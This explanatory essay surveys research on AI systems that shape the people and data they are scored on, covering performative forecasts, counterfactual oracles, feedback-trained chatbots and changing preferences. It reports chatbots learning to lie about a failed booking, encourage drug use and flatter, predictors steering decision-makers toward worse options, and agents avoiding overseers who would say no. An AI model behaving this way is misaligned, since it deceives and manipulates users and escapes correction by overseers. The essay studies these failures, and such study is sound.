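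*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named this effect *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. If a crash-prediction program trained on summer data is used in snow, its data have shifted, but the program did not cause the shift. An auto-induced shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. On the news site it is a kind of cheating, because the system improves its predictions by making readers more predictable, which the designers did not want.

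### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

On the news site, driving away unpredictable readers would make the program's predictions more accurate, so the incentive to do so is present. It stays hidden if the training method scores each prediction only on the click that follows, because the method then doesn't connect today's article with next month's readership. Another method might reveal the incentive, but the program might still not pursue it, because it is hard to learn which articles drive people away.

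Engineers can change what a system learns to do by changing the training method, even if they keep the score the same. Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to check for this.

In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers each round and is scored on its squared error. Both numbers are zero on average, so it should predict 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives a total squared error of 2 per round on average, while always predicting 0 for the first and 0.51 for the second gives only 1.26. A program fails the test if it learns to reduce its error this way.

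The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Cooperated last round | Defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| Defects now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the agent's immediate reward but takes 1 from its reward in the next round. The designers train the agent only on its immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means training has favoured an effect on the agent's future situation.

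Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed. Each learner still trained only on the current round, but those that happened to improve their own future did better later, and the replacement step copied them.

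Some failed even when selection took place after every round, which leaves an agent no time to benefit from cooperating. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation tends to go with the better column of the table. They found the same failure in Q-learning, which has no population and estimates the average reward of each action. In 10 of 30 runs it cooperated most of the time, though only from a starting point they had chosen to make this possible. The result resembles evidential reasoning in the twin prisoner's dilemma, but it comes from averaging rewards.

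Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When a learner cooperates in one round, the benefit in the next round goes to whichever learner takes its place. Population-based training ranks learners against each other, so cooperating helps a rival, and selection no longer favours cooperation. Failures fell to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with selection every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

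Context swapping did not work as a remedy on a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster and changed the readers more. Among learners with accuracy above 60%, it also caused more change for the same accuracy, and context swapping made no clear difference to this. The twenty copies of the site began with the same readers but drifted apart, so a learner that moved to another copy had to make different predictions. A real company would have a further difficulty because it has only one public, with no copies to swap learners between.

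Krueger and colleagues built the shortcut into these environments, so the tests show that a training method can expose it but don't measure how often real systems find one. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists other ways the same behaviour could arise. A model might search for the output with the highest expected score, or companies might compete and keep the models that score best. A model trained only on past events might also start to account for its own influence once it is in use.

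### Several forecasts that would each come true

Some researchers have proposed limiting powerful AI to answering questions, a design they call an oracle. An oracle controls no robots or bank accounts, but people act on its answers.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI announces a probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers respond, and the real probability becomes

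R(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance that the bank fails would each come true. The average squared error of a true forecast p is p(1 − p), which gives 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The 60% forecast therefore scores worst, while the other two score equally, even though the bank would probably survive under one and probably fail under the other. If readers reacted slightly differently and the highest true forecast were 95%, its error would be about 0.05, and the forecast that makes a run likely would score best.

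In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe the same danger in large language models, which they think may work as predictors of the world. In their example, a model forecasts that share prices will fall, and they fall because readers sell. Each reader is better off selling, even though all of them would prefer prices to rise. A predictor that prioritised accuracy would favour highly stable outcomes, which could include bad ones such as people's deaths, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

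It is uncertain whether a model would choose this way. The model's forecasts had no effect on the outcomes in its historical training data, so training neither rewards nor punishes it for taking such effects into account. Hubinger and colleagues treat its behaviour after training as an open question of generalisation, and they offer arguments rather than experiments.

### Why a false forecast can score better

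A *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what they believe, provided that the report doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail when the report does affect the event, even if only one forecast would come true.

The dining club with R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p is a simple case. Its only true forecast is 60%. If the club scores the forecast against each member by (y − p)², where y is 1 for those who come and 0 for the rest, the true forecast has an average error of 0.24. A forecast of 100% brings 80% of the members, so its error is 1 for the fifth who stay away and 0 for the others, which averages 0.20. The false forecast scores better because it makes the members act more alike.

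A little calculus shows why this is common. The expected squared error is

error(p) = R(p) − 2p · R(p) + p²

and its slope, with R′ for the slope of R, is

R′(p) · (1 − 2p) + 2 · (p − R(p))

The second term is the ordinary penalty for being wrong, and it is zero at a true forecast. The first term comes from the forecast's influence, and it is zero only if the forecast is 50% or if small changes in the forecast have no effect. Otherwise a forecaster can lower the error by moving away from the true forecast. At the newspaper's true forecast of 90%, the slope of the error is about −0.5, so a higher forecast has a lower error. The error is lowest, at 0.054, for a forecast of 100%, which raises the chance of a run to 94.6%.

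Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar results for smooth, strictly proper scoring rules. Under fairly broad conditions, a true forecast that is not at the edge of the range almost never gets the best score. They also show that, under squared error with two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most half the largest slope of R. For example, if each extra point in the forecast moves the outcome's probability by 0.2 points, the best-scoring forecast will be within 10 points of the truth.

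A better scoring rule only partly helps. With two outcomes, some rule will bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth, but the rewards become extremely uneven. A human expert might gain millions for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring it that close for every response of a given strength. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and squared error, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

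Changing the training procedure works better. If engineers hold the latest outcomes fixed while they fit the next forecast, training doesn't reward the forecast for influencing outcomes. Repeated retraining does this, and if it settles on a forecast, that forecast is performatively stable and therefore true. But which true forecast the public gets depends on the starting point. The newspaper's AI would end at 10% if it started at 59%, and at 90% if it started at 61%.

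### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed removing the readers from the score. Their *counterfactual oracle* writes an answer, and on rare occasions a random *erasure event* hides it from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The rest of the time the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. In symbols,

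reward = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 for an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle earns the most by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers cannot raise its reward, because whenever there are readers the reward is zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the same explanation in the form of a diagram.

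Predicting what would happen if nobody read the prediction suits warnings very well. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, someone who asks about future risks hopes that people will act on the answer and so make it false. For other questions, such a prediction can be the wrong answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors could read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle learned to predict 6, and the company earned 7.8 once investors read the forecast. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but nothing in the oracle's training rewarded finding it. The oracle's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts and stayed above zero on published ones.

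The design also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erasures, so its users must sometimes go without an answer, and a machine must be able to check the outcome. Users also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by having them happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning.

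Hubinger and colleagues still doubt that hiding the oracle's answer removes all its influence, because other AI systems may predict what the oracle would have said and people may act on those predictions. They think the oracle would have to imagine a world with no powerful AI in it.

Hudson considers a decision-maker who asks a predictor what would happen under each option. Suppose option A succeeds with probability 50% and option B with probability 25%, and the predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the predictor is honest, the decision-maker picks A and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance but forecasts B honestly, the decision-maker picks B and the expected score is −0.56. The predictor scores better by leading the decision-maker to choose the worse option, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

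Hudson's remedy uses two predictors and rewards each with its own score minus the other's. A switch to a more predictable option raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains. In a small simulation with eight actions, predictors without this remedy became more accurate about the chosen action and less accurate about all the others, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The remedy prevented this and also removed steering that a model had already learned. However, Hudson deliberately built the steering into the training, and the main theorem assumes all the predictors know the true probabilities.

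### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Developers can also train a chatbot on its users' approval, for instance by counting a thumbs-up as a reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Other language models played the users and rated replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. The researchers retrained the chatbot on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

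The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Users who wanted to take drugs or steal liked encouragement, so it encouraged them. It came to agree with extreme political opinions. When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the chatbot claimed the booking had gone through. With users who were undecided about something harmful, such as trying their first cigarette, it left out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.

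Only some of these behaviors change people. A chatbot that praises a user's existing opinion has only learned what that user likes. The false booking raises the rating by changing what the user believes, and the advice about smoking raises it by changing what the user does. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice experiment is unrealistic because the simulated users who chose the harmful act always had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.

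Only some real users are this easy to exploit. In a version of the drugs-and-theft conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users reward harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were about the same as before training.

Safeguards had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples until they made up as much as 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harm, though it improved scores on standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot began to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

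Researchers at Meta have since trained on reactions from real people. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that users can leave on a chatbot's message, which about 0.1% of messages receive. They trained three versions with different weights on predicted hearts and gave each at least a million live prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies with "bye" |
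|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye over and over for no reason. The extra hearts don't show that anyone's tastes had changed, since the same people may simply like warmer messages. The largest gain was from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. The true gain behind the 9.7% figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

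Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a longer loop at the same company in *CharacterFlywheel*. They built 15 versions of a model for conversation with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and drew training data for the later versions from users' conversations with earlier ones. They based the main reward on paid annotators' preferences and used noisier data on users' behaviour mostly to select training examples. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased use in week-long trials, by up to 19.4% on one measure.

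Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on user conversations scored it higher in more than 70% of comparisons, yet people used it less. It had started to overuse emojis. The developers changed the annotators' guidelines and the training data, and later versions used fewer emojis. The model's behaviour changed the developers' instructions and the new instructions changed the model, completing a reflexive loop that in this case corrected a fault.

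The data also seem to shift over time. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with the annotators 72.5% of the time on that month's batch and 57.2% on October's, where guessing would give 50%. The drop could reflect changes in the users, the chatbot's replies or the mix of conversations, and these figures are not enough to separate these causes.

OpenAI had a more public failure. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o on 25 April that year made ChatGPT flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, and that the company began to withdraw it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main reward. This fits the experiments but is not a clean test of them,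 because several changes, including ones to memory and fresher data, may have caused the problem in combination, according to an OpenAI statement quoted on Simon Willison's blog.

### Does short-sighted training solve the problem?

A natural objection is that changing people takes time. If developers reward a system only for immediate results, it gains nothing from making people easier to predict or please next month, so it should not learn to do this.

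Krueger's results support this, since the ordinary learners trained on the present round and passed both tests. But influencing people often brings an immediate reward. The newspaper's forecast changes the event it is scored on. In Williams's experiments, the conversations lasted one or two turns, which was long enough for a lie about a booking to get a good rating. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable, so this is weak evidence of what a better long-term method would learn.

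Selection can also bring back the effects that short-sighted training leaves out, as it did in population-based training. When Meta chooses between versions of a model by comparing a week of use, a version that gradually makes people more attached to it has an advantage, even if no single reply was rewarded for doing so. Nie and colleagues do not report that any version succeeded this way, and a week may be too short for much attachment to form.

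Short-sightedness causes its own harm. The needless goodbyes won hearts immediately but sacrificed the rest of the conversation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and plans to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but it would also reward any lasting change that makes users easier to satisfy. A theorem about planning horizons suggests that this incentive grows as a system looks further ahead.

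## Whose preferences count when an AI can change them

Even if a developer could forecast perfectly how a chatbot's replies would change its users over the next ten years, the forecast alone would not determine what the developer should train the chatbot to do. If users will come to love replies they would object to today, somebody has to decide whether the objection or the later approval counts.

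Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an everyday example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Even if the assistant had predicted this, it would have to go against one of her two wishes. If its developers had trained it to maximise her later satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, leaving her truly content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

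An AI system can also change what decision-makers prefer. In January, the manager who approves the system's purchases may want to check every bold proposal, but by December they may prefer to approve them without reading them. Even if the company has modelled the manager's trust in full detail, it still has to choose which of these preferences the system should satisfy.

### Adding the person to the model

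Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process so that the reward can change. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* has:

- a set of states s of the outside world;
- a set of cognitive states θ, which cover whatever affects a person's judgment of the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods;
- a set of actions a;
- a transition rule P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), under which an action can change the person as well as the world;
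- a separate reward function R_θ for each cognitive state.

R_θ also covers actions taken while the person is in another state. For example, on the day of her first request, Alice has a view about what the assistant should do on the day she craves a burger.

An engineer could treat θ as one more part of the state, as they might treat the manager's trust, and apply the usual methods to a single reward function R(s, θ, a). This implicitly has the person judge each action by the preferences they hold when it happens, which is only one of the possible answers. Carroll and colleagues prove that developers can turn the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process whatever rule they use to score a whole history, if necessary by storing the history in the state, so being able to do this is no reason to prefer one rule over another.

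Sometimes nobody has to choose which preferences count, because one policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call a situation with no such policy *normatively ambiguous*.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he stays one for as long as the system continues. If it stops, he goes back to his old self. He rates each action as follows:

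| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Bob currently wants the system never to show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would want the system to always show it to him. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

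Suppose the developers maximise the sum of Bob's ratings, each taken at the time of the action. Over H steps the totals are:

always show: −100 + 100(H − 1)

always do nothing: 10H

Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, 20 to 0. Showing the material scores higher over three steps (100 to 30) and over ten (800 to 100), because Bob objects only once and his later approval soon outweighs that objection.

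This objective therefore has an *influence incentive*. Write π* for a best policy and θ₀, θ₁, … for the person's successive cognitive states. An objective has an influence incentive if, for every best policy,

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | do nothing)

An objective has an influence incentive if a system cannot maximize it without changing how the person develops. This definition covers both good and bad changes, including side effects. If developers rewarded a system only for acting at random, and random actions happened to change people, that objective would also have an influence incentive.

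If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should arguably rate the first showing much lower. Over ten steps, any rating below −800 would make doing nothing the best policy. But Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings from 100 to 200, his earlier self could respond with a still lower number, and the two could go on like this forever. Adding up the ratings also assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 points from the other, which philosophers and economists have long disputed.

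Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she would rate at −100 now and at 100 once she had more energy. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the other system to convert Bob. Since the numbers are identical, no formula that uses only them can give both answers.

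This suggests the model leaves out something important, perhaps that Bob's new beliefs are false or that Diana hired the trainer for this purpose. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller model might distinguish the two cases, but they doubt developers could collect all the relevant information for a system that deals with all kinds of situations.

### Eight ways to count preferences

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. They test them partly on another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet. His AI assistant could give him the encouragement he needs to become one, but he would hate being a poet once he was one.

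| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Does the AI convert Bob? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at the moment of each action | Yes, over three steps or more | Later approval can outweigh any early objection |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes, even in one step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No, but it keeps him converted if he starts that way | Locks people in, and pushes Derek into a life he hates |
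| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | No | Gives up on improving people's judgment, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that the AI leaves their development unchanged | No | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | No, unless he is already converted | Ignores later harm and limits what the AI can do |
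| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the developers | Depends on the choice | Somebody must pick the right version, and the AI may still turn the person into another |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, compared with inaction | No | Often allows only inaction |

Several common training methods each roughly match a row of this table, though their developers did not intend to answer the question. A recommender system that learns from clicks over many visits uses something like real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's taste that day. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually resembles final reward, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. Developers who record a user's preferences once and then train a system to satisfy them over a long period use something close to initial reward.

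Under initial reward, the system gains nothing from changing the user's later ratings, but it can gain from keeping the user's preferences as they were. If developers record Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one, and to lead him back to those beliefs if he ever changes his mind. Recording his preferences again every year may not help, because he will probably ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot, which may encourage unhealthy thoughts if a patient approves of them at the start, even if the patient would otherwise have come to question them.

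Derek's case shows that a system can also lead people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. To satisfy his ambition, the assistant has to make him a poet, but being a poet makes him regret that ambition. He would then rate every further step at −10, but the assistant would keep encouraging him.

### How far ahead the system plans

Converting Bob led to more reward only over three steps or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for real-time reward. They consider a person with two possible cognitive states, in a world without chance, where the AI can move the person from the original state to the new one but not back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, there is an influence incentive for every sufficiently long planning horizon.

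Suppose a music service scores 5 points per session for a listener's enjoyment. It could spend some time changing the listener's taste, which would lose it 40 points once but raise its score to 6 points per session afterward. A service that plans 30 sessions ahead will leave the listener's taste alone, but one that plans a year of daily sessions ahead will change it. If the service plans far enough ahead, any lasting gain per session outweighs any one-off loss, however small the gain is.

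In this theorem, distant rewards count in full. If the developers multiply rewards by 0.9 for each session of delay, the extra point per session is worth at most 10 points in total, and the change is never worthwhile. With a factor of 0.99, it is worth up to 100 points, and the change is worthwhile again. The theorem also describes only the best policies. Experiments with simulated users have shown that training can find such policies, but a particular system may not learn one.

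Making the system plan only one step ahead, the obvious remedy, can make things worse. Suppose a news site's readers give an ordinary article 5 points and a clickbait headline 8, but after one piece of clickbait they lose trust in the site and give everything 2. A system that maximizes points for the next article alone will choose clickbait. One that plans three articles ahead will not start with clickbait, because that earns 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 points, while three ordinary articles earn 15. Its best plan is two ordinary articles followed by clickbait, for 18 points, since it doesn't count anything after the third article. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

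Before choosing a time horizon, developers would therefore need to know whether influence in their product is more likely to produce gains gradually or immediately.

### Changes that every version of a person accepts

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt at a cautious standard. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

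expected total of R_θ under π ≥ expected total of R_θ under inaction, for every reachable θ

The developers choose a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

This standard allows some influence. A tutor might change a pupil's attitude to mathematics in a way that both the bored pupil and the later enthusiast prefer to no tutoring. But for Bob, only inaction passes, because his present self rejects every showing. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the standard would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, since inaction always passes.

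The rule also has the odd consequence of giving a veto to every version of Bob that the system could produce, including ones that would exist only if it misbehaved. Suppose the system could show Bob a documentary about how conspiracy theories spread, which he would rate at 20, compared with 10 for inaction. If Bob the conspiracy theorist would rate the documentary at −200, it fails the test, even though that Bob may never exist. The rule therefore allows a system to do less when it has more ways of corrupting people.

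It can also be unclear what counts as inaction. A recommender has to put something on the screen. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as equivalent to inaction, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Choosing for changing selves

Philosophers have studied the same problem in decisions that people make about their own lives. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. If he does ask in middle age, it is hard to say whether she should follow his earlier wishes or his later ones.

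Many people side with the young nobleman, which supports something like initial reward. But Parfit also considers a man who wanted to be a poet when he was young and no longer does. Few people think he has to write poems for the sake of his younger self. Alice's request to her assistant resembles the nobleman's to his wife, but Alice's assistant may have spent months changing her mind, whereas the wife did nothing to change her husband's.

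Edna Ullmann-Margalit's essay *Big Decisions* (2006) is about choices that transform the person who makes them and cannot be undone. In one example, a man puts off having children because he doesn't want to become as boring as his friends who have them. He then has a child, becomes boring as he feared, and is happy. He chose badly by his old standards but well by his new ones, and Ullmann-Margalit doubts that there is a neutral standard by which to call such a choice rational. The essay also describes *drifting*, in which someone takes many small steps without noticing that they add up to a big decision. This seems closer to what happens with a recommender, where a user can become a conspiracy theorist by choosing one video after another, without ever being asked whether they want to become one.

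L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) adds that people often cannot know beforehand what a new life would be like. In one example, you have a chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have become vampires say they love it, but the change may have altered their preferences, so you can't tell whether their approval is evidence that it would be good for you. High ratings from long-time chatbot users raise a similar doubt. Paul suggests that in such cases we can choose based partly on whether we want to find out who we would become.

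In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw a different lesson from Paul. They argue that an AI that anchors people to their present values may keep them from experiences that would have helped them grow.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that people should act on a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and future selves. To apply this to Bob, suppose that each of his selves over ten steps rates the whole sequence. If the system does nothing, all ten rate it at 100. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, the first Bob rates the sequence at −1,000 and the other nine rate it at 1,000. With equal weights, always showing him conspiracy theories has an average rating of 800, compared with 100 for doing nothing. Doing nothing rates higher only if the first Bob has more than 45% of the total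 weight.

The weights therefore determine the answer, and they cannot be derived from the ratings. Also, Pettigrew is writing about people who choose for themselves. If an AI system makes the choice instead, it determines what most of the selves in the average will be like, a bit like a candidate who can create new voters.

### Learning a goal without controlling the answer

Having an AI learn what people want, instead of giving it a fixed objective, may not avoid these problems. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while already acting to maximise it. If the agent learns by asking people, it may be able to affect their answers.

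They define two conditions for a good learning process:

- It is *unriggable* if the agent's policy makes no difference, on average, to the reward function it will end up with.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's actions can only help it find out what those facts are.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier.

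If the parents always agree, it makes no difference which one the child asks, and the process is uninfluenceable. If instead each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent they ask, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's career still depends on which parent they ask. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

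Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as White or as Black, and the agent earns a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. Either way, there is an even chance that the reward will be for a White win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

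Armstrong and colleagues ran the career example on a small grid where every move reduces the reward by 0.1. They trained one agent to maximise whatever reward function it ended up with, and took the mother's answer as the correct one. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother, received the expected answer, and walked back to collect the money. Its total reward was 9.5, whereas going straight to the money would have given it 9.9.

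When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Until it asked, it gave banking a 50% chance of being right, so it took the money and credited itself with 4.9. By the correct standard it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9. An office assistant that learns to stop consulting a manager who would probably say no is doing much the same thing.

One remedy is to tie the goal to something the agent cannot affect. Suppose the developers tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will seal in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own function and put that in the envelope. It gains nothing by doing this if the developers instead tell it to maximise the function that the person *would have* put in the envelope had the developers never switched the agent on. The counterfactual oracle, which earns points only for answers that nobody reads, uses the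 same idea.

In the grid experiments this remedy removed the bad behaviour. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it requires developers to work out a great deal rigorously in advance, and that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The remedy also protects the goal but not necessarily the person. An agent with a permanent record of Derek's original ambition could not tamper with the record, but it would still make him an unhappy poet.

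### Limits on influence

Two proposals from 2026 start from the assumption that AI systems will change people's preferences whatever developers do. Kanwal and Tran propose *bounded influence*, a limit on how far a system may move someone from the path they would otherwise have taken. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The system must satisfy

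Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

B is a budget for the total, and Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change.

Suppose someone's interest in long articles, measured from 0 to 100, would stay at 50 without the system. With B = 60 and δ = 5, a system that lowers it by one point a week for ten weeks uses 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 points of the budget, but breaks the second rule in the sixth week. A system that lowers it by five points in the first week and holds it there for the other nine uses 50 points and breaks neither rule. As written, δ limits how far a person's interest can move but not how suddenly. To limit speed, the rule would have to restrict the change in Δ from one step to the next. The formula also compares averages, so a system that was equally likely to push someone 20 points up or down would use none of its budget.

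These faults are in what Kanwal and Tran present as a sketch, without experiments or suggested values for B and δ. They combine it with other constraints, including *reflective endorsement*, which requires that the person at the end would not reject what happened. Bob the conspiracy theorist would easily pass that test. He would probably fail another, *epistemic integrity*, which requires that the system not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. This constraint uses some of the information that the ratings of Bob and Diana left out.

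How we judge an AI's influence on someone's preferences depends on the baseline we compare it with. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a teaching program with a human tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention works for preventing manipulation but is inadequate for someone whose current path involves addiction or discrimination.

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, worry about the opposite danger, that personal assistants will hold people back while society changes around them. In their model, a user's values follow a changing social environment at a learning rate w. The assistant keeps a running estimate of the user's values, which it updates at rate λ, and it pulls the user towards that estimate with strength α. If the environment changes at a steady pace, the number of steps by which the user ends up behind it is

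(α + λ) ÷ (λ · w)

With the standard values of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, a user without an assistant is 20 steps behind. An assistant with α = 0.1 doubles this to 40 steps, and one with α = 0.5 raises it to 120. Faster updating shortens the lag, to 24 steps with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5.

The user may not notice the pull, because the gap between the user and the assistant's estimate is 1/λ, or 10 steps, however strong the pull is. The assistant seems to understand the user equally well in every case, so the user has no reason to stop relying on it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In an extension of the model, institutions also follow the values of the population, and the assistants then slow the whole society.

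The proposed remedy is an assistant that reduces its influence on the user when the user falls behind and updates its estimate faster. In simulations, this released users after a sudden social change. A real assistant would have to measure how far behind the user was, which requires knowing which values suit the times.

This is harder than it looks in the model, which assumes that society always moves in the right direction. The model's assistant always pulls towards the past, so a stronger pull unsurprisingly does more harm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish healthy change from harmful change, and that attachment to older values could protect people if, for example, society began to abandon human rights.

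Bounded influence would count both the danger of an assistant changing someone and the danger of it keeping them from changing, since either moves them off the path they would have taken. But it would treat an assistant that stopped a user from drifting into conspiracy theories on their own the same as one that led the user into them.

### Which influence is legitimate

Teachers, doctors and friends change what people want, and most of us are glad they do. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea that education should shape desires back to Aristotle, and point out that public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Carroll and colleagues note that influence is the main purpose of some AI products, such as tutors and therapy chatbots. If all advice changes people, banning influence would remove most of what makes advice useful.

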